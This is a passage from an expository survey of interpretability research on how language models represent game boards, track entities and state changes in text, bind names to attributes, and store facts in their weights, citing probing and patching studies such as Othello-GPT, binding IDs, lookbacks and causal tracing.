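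The linear probe had failed because it was trained to predict the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced black and white with "mine" and "yours", defined relative to the player whose turn it is, and kept "empty" as the third label. This raised the accuracy of a linear probe from 75% to 99.6%. The direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black can't use it. A poor probe result may therefore show only that the researcher's categories differ from the model's.

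This discovery also made the intervention much simpler. To change a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one probe direction v to the hidden state in each layer:

new h = h + αv

This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method. Garg later computed a baseline using only a record of who placed each disc, ignoring all flips. The baseline reaches 80% accuracy for black and white, more than the linear probe achieved, and 81% for "mine" and "yours". Only the increase from 81% to 99% requires information about flips.

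In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features.

### A world model or many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the model updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Critics argue that the model may carry out both steps with a large collection of narrow rules. For instance, when someone has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, so later layers have to correct it.

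The design of a transformer helps explain this. A person would take the board from the previous move and flip a few discs. Othello-GPT can't repeat that step through a whole game, because a game has up to 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. Its early layers can't use a board completed in deeper layers, so the model has to rebuild the board at every move from partly processed information.

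The model doesn't always need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler clues may be enough. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, with only 0.112 errors on average, so the model was evidently using the board along with some shortcuts.

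A network can use local rules and still have a world model if the rules produce a common representation that the rest of the network uses, and the editing experiments suggest that they do. The practical question is whether the rules fit together well enough for the model to handle unfamiliar sequences. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two behavioural tests for this. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the model recognises the continuations that are valid in only one of those states.

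Checking only whether a model's next move is legal can miss large errors. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are almost never full.

They also trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. The models nearly always chose a legal next turn, and a linear probe could read the current intersection at least 91% of the time. But on the compression test, where a perfect model scores 1, the models scored between 0.05 and 0.50. The model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of trips. That share fell to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, and to 6% when they replaced 10%.

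The Othello results depended on the training data. The model trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The model trained on championship games failed both tests and broke down immediately after a detour, even though the usual probe and next-move tests had shown little difference between the two models. Experts avoid many legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules. The championship model was also trained on only about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for the other model, so the difference could come from the style of play, the amount of data, or both.

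Large language models from the same period had similar problems with ordinary text. In Vafa and colleagues' seating puzzles, GPT-4 answered every fully specified puzzle correctly but scored only 0.21 for compression. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made small changes to conversations, such as replacing "apples and oranges" with "apples or oranges", and asked yes-or-no questions about them. In the hand-written part of the test, Phi-3.5-mini was right on 79% of the original conversations and 74% of the altered ones, but it got a conversation and all its variants right only 49% of the time. Some failures had little to do with tracking the situation, since GPT-3.5 answered 94% of the questions correctly when the answer was "no" and only 53% when it was "yes". These models are now well behind the state of the art.

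### Does the model hold the state or only the events?

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, November 2026) shows how easily a decoder can be mistaken for a situation model. Liu used bAbI, a collection of simple generated stories in which people move between rooms and carry objects, and tried to recover the location of every object after each sentence from Qwen2.5-7B's layer 14 hidden state at the sentence's final punctuation mark.

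A linear probe that predicted the objects' locations directly was right only 42.0% of the time. Liu then split the problem in two. One decoder predicted where each person was, another predicted who was holding each object, and a fixed rule combined their predictions:

- if someone is holding the object, its location is that person's current location;
- if nobody is holding it, its location is the same as after the previous sentence.

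Every object starts in an unknown location. Here is the rule applied to a three-sentence story:

| Sentence | Mary's location | Who holds the football | The football's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary went to the garden. | garden | nobody | unknown |
| Mary picked up the football. | garden | Mary | garden |
| Mary went to the kitchen. | kitchen | Mary | kitchen |

The third sentence doesn't mention the football, but the rule moves it with Mary. If she then put the ball down and left, the second part of the rule would keep it in the kitchen.

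The rule alone didn't help much. When a small neural network made independent predictions for each sentence, accuracy was 46.2%. The network identified an object's holder 74.6% of the time but a person's location only 50.9% of the time, and an error in either can put the object in the wrong room.

Accuracy rose to 98.1% when the decoder could carry information from one sentence to the next. This version used each sentence's hidden state to score the possible states of the situation and the possible changes between them, then chose the sequence of states with the highest total score. For example, it could favour a change in Mary's location at "Mary went to the kitchen" and no change at a sentence about someone else. When the scores for changes were the same at every sentence, accuracy was 67.4%.

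The 98.1% figure comes from a decoder that can use later sentences to correct its predictions about earlier ones. A version that used only the text so far still reached 97.3%. It worked with probabilities:

P(football in room r now) = P(nobody holds it) × P(it was in r before) + the sum over people of P(that person holds it) × P(that person is in r)

Suppose the football was certainly in the garden before the third sentence. The decoder gives a 90% chance that Mary is holding it and a 10% chance that nobody is. It also gives an 80% chance that Mary is in the kitchen and a 20% chance that she is in the garden. The football is then in the kitchen with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and in the garden with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

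These scores don't show that Qwen keeps track of the football, because the decoder needed only the events in each sentence and could compute the state of the world itself. Liu also ran the decoder on the input embeddings of the current sentence, which are the vectors for its words before any layer has processed them. They contain nothing from earlier sentences, yet accuracy was 98.5%, at least as good as with the hidden states. The decoder's training had also included people's correct locations and the correct holders, and Liu had supplied the rule for combining them.

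The low scores without a memory don't prove that Qwen lacks a situation model either. Liu read one token per sentence in one layer, but the model can attend to all the earlier tokens. It may keep the relevant information at the words "Mary" and "football" and combine it only when a question requires it. Which tokens to read therefore depends on how the model links entities to their attributes (binding).

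The beaker swap is similarly ambiguous. The transplanted vectors could have represented an empty beaker, or they could have represented that someone drained it, leaving T5's decoder to infer that it was empty. An experiment could separate these explanations by emptying a beaker in different ways, such as draining it or pouring its contents into another beaker. If a probe trained on examples of one method works on the other, and vectors from both have the same effect when transplanted, the vectors probably represent the resulting state.

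Othello-GPT has already passed a test of this kind. Its predictions followed the edited board even when no legal game could have produced it, so the edit can't have worked by imitating a different legal game. This result is better evidence of a stored state than any decoding score for Qwen, but it comes from a small model trained on millions of games with the same rules.

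## How models link entities to facts and follow changes

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To work out which city Bob lives in, a model needs to record not only the four names but also that Bob goes with Thailand and not with France. Researchers call this binding. The pairing exists only in this text, so the record has to be in the hidden states, but the model relies on its weights to get from Thailand to Bangkok.

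### A label shared by each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same label, which they call a binding ID. To find Bob's country, the model looks for the country that has Bob's label. In their account, a label is a vector that the model adds to the hidden state:

state at a name = f(name) + b(k)

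state at a country = g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g give the vectors for the name and the country themselves, b and c give the labels, and k is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea on LLaMA-30B, a model from Meta's first LLaMA generation. They replaced the hidden states at "France" with those from a text with a different country in the same place. If that country was Peru, for instance, the model should put Alice in Lima and leave Bob in Bangkok, and its answers did change this way. They then altered each token's position information so that the two names seemed to have traded places. The answers hardly changed, so the label must be stored in the hidden state.

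The most direct test was to swap the labels without touching the names or countries. This requires only the difference between two labels, which averaging over many texts can isolate:

d = average state at the second country − average state at the first country ≈ c(2) − c(1)

They estimated d from 500 samples, added it to the state at "France" and subtracted it from the state at "Thailand". If the account is right, the model should now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table gives the percentage of answers that still matched the original text.

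| Change to the hidden states | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Swap the country labels | 0 | 3 |
| Swap the name labels | 0 | 1 |
| Swap both | 97 | 99 |
| Random vectors of the same length, at the countries | 98 | 100 |

Swapping both sets of labels restores the right answers because each name again shares a label with its own country.

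Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the swaps worked better in larger models. The labels also carried over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, labels from a fruit task gave 80% accuracy and labels from a coloured-shapes task gave 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and about 31% for random vectors. But the researchers also found a question-answering task that the model solved in another way.

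### Looking back for the answer

The labels explain how a model could record a pairing, but not how it later finds the right entry. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced this step in LLaMA-7B. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and then asked what one box contained. They found four groups of attention heads, 72 heads in total, with each group passing information to the next. The heads locate the queried box in the list, send its position to the last token, and use that position to fetch the object. When the researchers replaced all the other heads' outputs with averages, accuracy stayed at 66%, the same as the full model's.

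Two versions of the model trained further on arithmetic reached 82%. The same 72 heads accounted for 72% to 73% on their own, so the extra training mostly strengthened an existing mechanism.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a general pattern that they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token next to some useful information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload forward. For Alice and Bob, the steps are roughly as follows:

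1. At "Alice" and "Bob", the hidden states come to include a label for the order of mention, first or second.
2. At "Thailand", attention copies in Bob's label. The hidden state there now contains an address (second person) and a payload (Thailand). "France" gets Alice's label in the same way.
3. When the question mentions Bob, attention finds the earlier "Bob" and copies the label for "second" to the end of the question. This copy is the pointer.
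4. At the last token, the pointer forms the query and the address at "Thailand" forms a matching key, so attention goes to "Thailand" rather than "France".
5. Attention brings the payload to the last token. The weights also have to supply the step from Thailand to Bangkok, either here or earlier.

A model that reads from left to right processes a passage without access to any question that comes after it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is why the model stores labelled information that could help answer many questions.

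They traced the process through the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories in which one character fills a container with beer and another fills a second container with coffee. The words for the characters and containers carried labels for them in layers 20 to 34, and the words for the drinks carried these labels in layers 33 to 38. The model needs two lookbacks to answer a question about these stories, one to determine whether the answer is the first or second drink and another to retrieve the drink itself. The last token held the drink's position, first or second, in layers 34 to 52 and received the drink itself between layers 52 and 56.

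One experiment shows that the last token holds a pointer before it holds an answer. In the original story, beer came first and coffee second, and the right answer was coffee. In another story, the right answer was tea, which came first. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state from the tea story into the original run. When they copied the state after layer 56, the model answered "tea". But when they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was not the right answer to either story. The copied state evidently represented "the first drink", and the model looked that up in the original story. The researchers also ran experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

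### Three ways to find an entry

Order of mention works well for two or three pairs. For longer lists, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine it with two other methods. They separated the three by copying the last token's hidden state between texts like these:

| | Text the model is answering | Text that supplies the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
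| Second pair | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third pair | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Without the copy, the answer is "tea". Under the **positional** mechanism, the copied state contains a position ("second pair"), so the model should answer "jam". Under the **lexical** mechanism, the state contains the name in the question ("whatever goes with Ann"), so the model should answer "ale". Under the **reflexive** mechanism, the state points directly to the word "pie", so the model should answer "pie".

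The reflexive mechanism matters for questions such as "Who loves tea?" The answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in the text, so the hidden state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea for a lexical search to match. The model first has to find the pair and produce a pointer to "Tim". To check that this is a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied a hidden state that pointed to a word missing from the original text. The model didn't produce that word. When they copied the state from one layer later, after retrieval, the model produced it.

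They tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on two tasks, and ran two of the models on all ten of their tasks. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of cases in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position. The researchers described the combination with a simple formula for the score of each group i:

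score(i) = bell curve centred on the position + bonus if i is the lexical match + bonus if i is the reflexive match

The bell curve is wider for positions in the middle of the list. For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone, without the spread, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

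With 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups, Gemma's positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The lexical mechanism also weakened. These changes may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

Later work still finds that order matters most for short lists. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), the relevant fact's position among the facts in the text explained 66% of the variation that questions produced in Qwen's hidden states, 49% in Llama's and 29% in Gemma's. The identity of the person in the question explained none of it.

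### Following changes in the box task

In 2023, Kim and Schuster introduced a test that requires the model to update pairings, which none of these experiments did. As *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes it, the text lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives between 1 and 12 operations that change them. The model has to state what the boxes contain at the end. If no operation affects a box, the model can copy the answer from the opening description, so the test scores those cases separately.

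*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this task to study Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama 3.1 70B, which date from 2023 and 2024. In one example, Box 1 starts with a peach. The prompt then gives instructions to put a watch into Box 1, remove a jar from Box 2 and move an apple from Box 0 to Box 1. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should name the peach, the watch and the apple.

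The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the final "the". One set predicted which box each object was in, and another predicted only whether each object was in the queried box. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set's accuracy stayed below 0.3 in CodeLlama, while the second set's reached almost 0.9. A third set identified which objects the text had mentioned. The hidden state at the last token therefore seems to encode which objects were mentioned and which are in the queried box, but not the contents of all seven boxes.

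These two accuracies exaggerate the difference, because the second task is much easier. With seven boxes, a probe that always answered "not in this box" would be right for about six out of seven mentioned objects. Recall and precision are more informative. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually in it.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether the model processes the operations one at a time in successive layers. If it did, the contents of Box 1 before the last operation should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. They found no such order in CodeLlama or Llama and concluded that the last token gathers the relevant information in parallel.

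The models often got the task wrong in the format used for probing. CodeLlama named the exact contents of non-empty boxes at most 29% of the time. Llama's accuracy was between 26% and 56% with empty boxes included. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised Llama's accuracy to 91% after one change to the queried box and 57% after seven. These frequent errors make the failure to find a complete map less surprising, although the comparison between layers used only cases that the model got right.

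### A tag on the object, not the box

The model handles putting an object into a box much as it handles the opening description. It adds another object-box pairing and later retrieves it by order of mention, partly with different attention heads. Removing an object is harder, because the original sentence that put the jar in Box 2 remains in the context, where attention heads can still read it.

Tang and colleagues compared the removed object's score with and without the removal sentence. The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but raised the removed object's score much less, so its score fell relative to the others. This happened even when the question was about a different box.

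They then trained probes to tell whether an object was absent from a box, present in it or removed from it. In the removal sentence, the probes could detect this both at the word for the object and at the box number. To find out which the model used, they erased the information from one place at a time. Erasing it at the object brought the removed object back into the answer, while erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model was therefore using a tag that meant "the jar is gone" rather than the more precise information that the jar was gone from Box 2.

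In the standard box task, this shortcut always works because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations where it would fail and wrote 300 prompts for each. The table shows how often the object wrongly disappeared from the answer and how often erasing the tag in the best single layer restored it.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: object vanished | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama 3.1 70B: object vanished | Llama 3.1 70B: repaired |
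|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The hat example has the highest failure rates, but its instruction is odd, and a reader might assume that the writer had named the wrong box. The two-pill example is a fairer test because the instruction makes sense and the second pill clearly remains. Llama almost never failed when the text put the peach back, so a later sentence can override the tag, at least in the larger model. The 50% repair rate in that row is based on only about three failures.

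### Maintained while reading or assembled when asked

These results could mean either that a model revises a situation model after each sentence, so the answer is ready before the question comes, or that it keeps a record of each sentence's content and assembles the relevant part when asked. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) tested these two explanations against each other in Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

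In one example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model reads an instruction to swap the contents of R and S, then a question about what R contains. A model that maintained the state would attach the sock to R on reading the swap instruction. A model that assembled the answer when asked would keep the original pairings, use the swap to redirect the question from R to S, and retrieve the sock from the opening description.

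Oh and Demberg's patching experiments support assembly. Information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence on its way to the answer, but information about the sock came directly from its original mention. Replacing the hidden state at the end of the prompt also had more effect than replacing it at the end of the swap sentence. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads reached 89% accuracy, while the whole model reached 100% and random sets of heads reached 34%.

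They also copied the attention pattern of one group of heads from a prompt whose answer was the first object in the list. This raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, by 6.79, but in a control test it raised the score of the other prompt's own object by only 0.26. These heads evidently carry information about where to find an entry rather than what it contains.

A good reply to the argument from Tang's probes is that a transformer keeps every earlier token available, so it doesn't need to compress the contents of seven boxes into the vector at one word. It could instead record each box's current contents at the latest sentence about that box.

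Tang and colleagues looked for such pieces by training probes at the box numbers in each operation. In CodeLlama, the probes found only 29% of the objects in the box at that point, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. But the probes read only the last layer, and later tokens can't attend to what that layer computes. A record that the model could use later would have to exist in an earlier layer, and the model might have overwritten it by the last one. Probes in the middle layers would be a better test.

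The 2021 beaker-swap experiment doesn't settle the question for these models, because T5's encoder can revise its representation of an early token using later tokens. High decoding scores don't settle it either, because a decoder can assemble the information itself, as Liu showed.

A model may answer a question without using relevant information that a simple probe can read. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a different trait. At a single token in one character's description, probes could read both that character's trait and the previous character's, in nearly unrelated directions. The model used the information about the previous character to answer questions about who came after whom and to detect conflicts between neighbours, but not to answer direct questions such as whether anyone in the story was tall.

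The evidence favours the view that the open models in these experiments assemble a fact when they are asked about it, using pairings and removal tags that they worked out while reading and that their hidden states already contain. Probing only the end of a story may therefore miss a fact that the model would state correctly if asked, so it is worth adding a question and probing the hidden states there as well.

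Newer models may work differently. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote sentences that seem to require two pairings at one token, such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food." Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had trouble with questions about these sentences, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. None of these studies examined the hidden states of a leading commercial model. A model that reasons in writing can also list the contents of the boxes after each step, which puts the current state into the text. Tang and colleagues suggest this helps because each step then depends on a shorter stretch of text.

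### Small models that combine changes across layers

Transformers can learn to combine a series of changes when trained on a task that requires it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each shuffle in a sequence of 100.

Some of the models learned a method that combines neighbouring shuffles in groups. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one larger shuffle, and it doesn't matter which neighbours one combines first:

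((a₁a₂)(a₃a₄))((a₅a₆)(a₇a₈)) = a₁a₂a₃a₄a₅a₆a₇a₈

In the ideal version of this method, one layer combines pairs of shuffles, the next combines those pairs into groups of four, and a third combines all eight. Each additional layer doubles the number of shuffles the model can combine, so 100 shuffles need about seven layers instead of 100. Other models first worked out whether the number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then used a similar grouping method to choose among the rest.

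The evidence came from probes and patching. The share of arrangements that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. In the patching experiments, the researchers changed the first shuffle and then restored the original hidden states for an opening stretch of the sequence. They had to restore much longer stretches in deeper layers to recover the answer, as expected if the information had moved further along the sequence with each layer. They found no sign that the models processed the shuffles one by one.

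These models do compute the current state at every step, but their training rewarded this. Predicting ordinary text rarely requires a complete inventory after each sentence. Tang and colleagues also point out that the operations in their study name the objects involved, so a model can often find the answer by searching for those names. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the grouping method for situations described in ordinary language.

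### People and models on short stories

The box task is also hard for people, at least without pen and paper. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) compared people and models on short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, Sophia puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. The question is where the key is now.

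The 48 participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Their accuracy fell from 87% for the simplest stories to 65% for those with three objects when they had to supply the location themselves, and from 89% to 76% when they chose between two options. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. The researchers excluded participants who scored below 50% on a task, so the averages are probably somewhat higher than they would be for people in general.

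Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, were close to perfect at every level. For the smaller models, the researchers compared the probability of a continuation that put the object in the right place with that of one that didn't. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 54% with 70 million weights to 90% with 12 billion, and according to Drożdż and Heilbron, it matched human accuracy at 410 million. Earlier work with the box task had found reliable tracking only in models with billions of weights and extensive training on code. Replacing the objects with invented words or unlikely things, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, so the models weren't guessing based on which objects usually go in which containers.

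The stories show that small models can follow explicit movements in natural-sounding text, but not whether they maintain the state. In the published examples, every sentence describing a move names the object and its new location, so a model can answer by finding the last sentence about moving the key. If Sophia put the key in a bag and then carried the bag to another room, that search wouldn't be enough, because no sentence would mention the key changing rooms.

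## Finding where a fact is stored in the weights

Binding explains how a model finds "Thailand" in a text, but the step from Thailand to Bangkok comes from training. A typical open model uses the same billions of weights on every token, so running it doesn't reveal which of them supply "Bangkok". Researchers look for those weights mainly by changing parts of the model and checking which answers change. Most researchers have focused on the MLP layers because these can work like a memory.

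### An MLP layer as a memory

MLP layers account for about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described each layer as a set of keys and values:

output = f(x Kᵀ) V

Here x is the hidden state at one token, K and V are weight matrices, and f is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K is a key, the matching row of V is its value, and together they make up one neuron. The keys and values in an MLP layer are weights, unlike those in attention.

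The layer compares x with each neuron's key. The better the match, the higher the neuron's activation, and the more of its value goes into the output. Suppose a layer has two neurons and each hidden state has two numbers. A high first number in the output makes "Paris" more likely, and a high second number makes "Warsaw" more likely.

| | Key | Value | Activation for x = (2, 1) | Activation for x = (1, 3) |
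|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (−1, 1) | (4, 0) | 0 (ReLU replaces −1) | 2 |
| Output of the layer | | | (0, 6) | (8, 3) |

If the hidden state at "Poland" is (2, 1), the layer pushes towards "Warsaw". Setting neuron 1's activation to zero removes this push. For the other input, both neurons are active, so the layer outputs a blend of their values.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 keys and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly about wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes". Patterns in the upper layers were more often about meaning, such as passages about television shows.

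The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word that a value favoured most matched the next word of the key's top passage at most 3.5% of the time, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but too low to call the values a table of facts. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value description, which is a good account of how the layer computes but doesn't settle whether one neuron holds one fact.

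### Knowledge neurons

We can test three things about a component that might hold a fact. It is **necessary** if the model loses the fact without it, **sufficient** if its activity can restore the fact when the model lacks the usual clues, and **specific** if interfering with it doesn't affect other facts.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT-base for neurons that support individual facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Suppose a neuron's normal activation is a, and P(z) is the probability of the right answer when its activation is z. The neuron's score is

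score = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα = P(a) − P(0)

The researchers approximated the integral by raising the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. They kept the high-scoring neurons for each prompt, then discarded any that didn't also score high for most other wordings of the same fact, since those neurons probably responded to grammar or to particular words.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. But Dai and colleagues had adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five, so the small number is not evidence that facts are compact. The overlap between facts is better evidence. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09.

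Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. The fact's neurons clearly contribute to the answer, but the answer kept most of its probability without them, so this is weak evidence that they are necessary. Doubling their activations doesn't test whether they are sufficient, because the prompt still named the subject and the relation.

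The neurons may also not be specific to facts. Niu and colleagues later applied the same scoring method to BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 and found that it also picks out neurons for grammatical patterns. Changing those neurons usually shifted probabilities without changing the model's top answer.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It compares three runs of the same prompt:

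1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every hidden state.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. **Restored run.** They keep the noise but put back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

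Two differences in the probability of "Seattle" give the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

If the three probabilities are 40%, 10% and 25%, the total effect is 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 15, so restoring that one state recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the average total effect was 18.6 points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

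Meng and colleagues then repeated the restorations while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one in a higher layer worked about as well as before. The early states therefore depended on the middle MLP layers to help produce the answer. They concluded that these layers retrieve properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

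Causal tracing shows that a hidden state is partly sufficient for the model to recall a fact. It does not show that the state is necessary, because other states may carry the same information. It also does not show that the state is specific to that fact. The clean state at "Needle" identifies the building, so it would probably also help the model answer a question about the building's height. Like other patching experiments, causal tracing tests hidden states, not weights. Meng and colleagues tried to connect the two by editing a middle layer's weights to change a fact, but such an edit can succeed in a layer that did not hold the original fact.

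### Learned masks

Neurons and layers may be the wrong units to search for. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, noted that single neurons often take part in several behaviours, and searched for individual weights instead. They trained a mask, which assigns a one or a zero to each weight, while the weights themselves stayed frozen. The training had three aims:

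- without the selected weights, the model's predictions for the target facts should become as close as possible to random guesses;
- its predictions for other facts and for ordinary text should stay the same;
- the selection should be as small as possible.

They tested sets of 11 to 40 related statements, such as "A house is a building", on versions of GPT-2. The masks selected about 1.4% of the weights on average. For statements from WordNet, a database of word meanings, removing the selected weights raised the model's perplexity on the target facts by 591. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so the model had become much less certain of the right word. Perplexity on other facts hardly changed. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights raised perplexity by 24 on the target facts and by 15 on the others.

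These results show necessity and specificity for a set of facts, but Bayazit and colleagues did not test whether the removed weights could supply the facts by themselves. Even in the smallest GPT-2, 1.4% is hundreds of thousands of weights, which is a lot for fewer than 20 WordNet statements. Most of those weights must also be used for other things, because the model has too few weights to give every such set of facts that many of its own.

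### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured that room by training small models on invented biographies. Each person has a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Without the name, one person's details take about 47.6 bits to specify, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a model learns N people perfectly, and the names come from a pool of 160 million, it has stored about

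bits = N × log₂(160,000,000 / N) + N × 47.6

For a million people, that is 55 million bits. If the model makes mistakes, the formula subtracts the information the model is missing, measured by the probabilities it gives to the correct names and details.

After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. They learned a dataset almost perfectly if it needed no more than 1.8 bits per weight, so the million biographies would fit in about 31 million weights. With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight.

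Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models with no MLP layers. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, these models stored as much per weight as ordinary models, so attention layers can hold facts too. With 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers lowered capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. A search confined to MLP layers could therefore miss some facts, though these results don't show where a model with both kinds of layer stores them.

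Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, reported a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token therefore contains 11 bits and a sequence 704. There is no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memory:

bits memorized = bits in the dataset − bits still needed to specify it, given the model's predictions

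They increased the size of the dataset until this number stopped rising, and divided the maximum by the number of weights.

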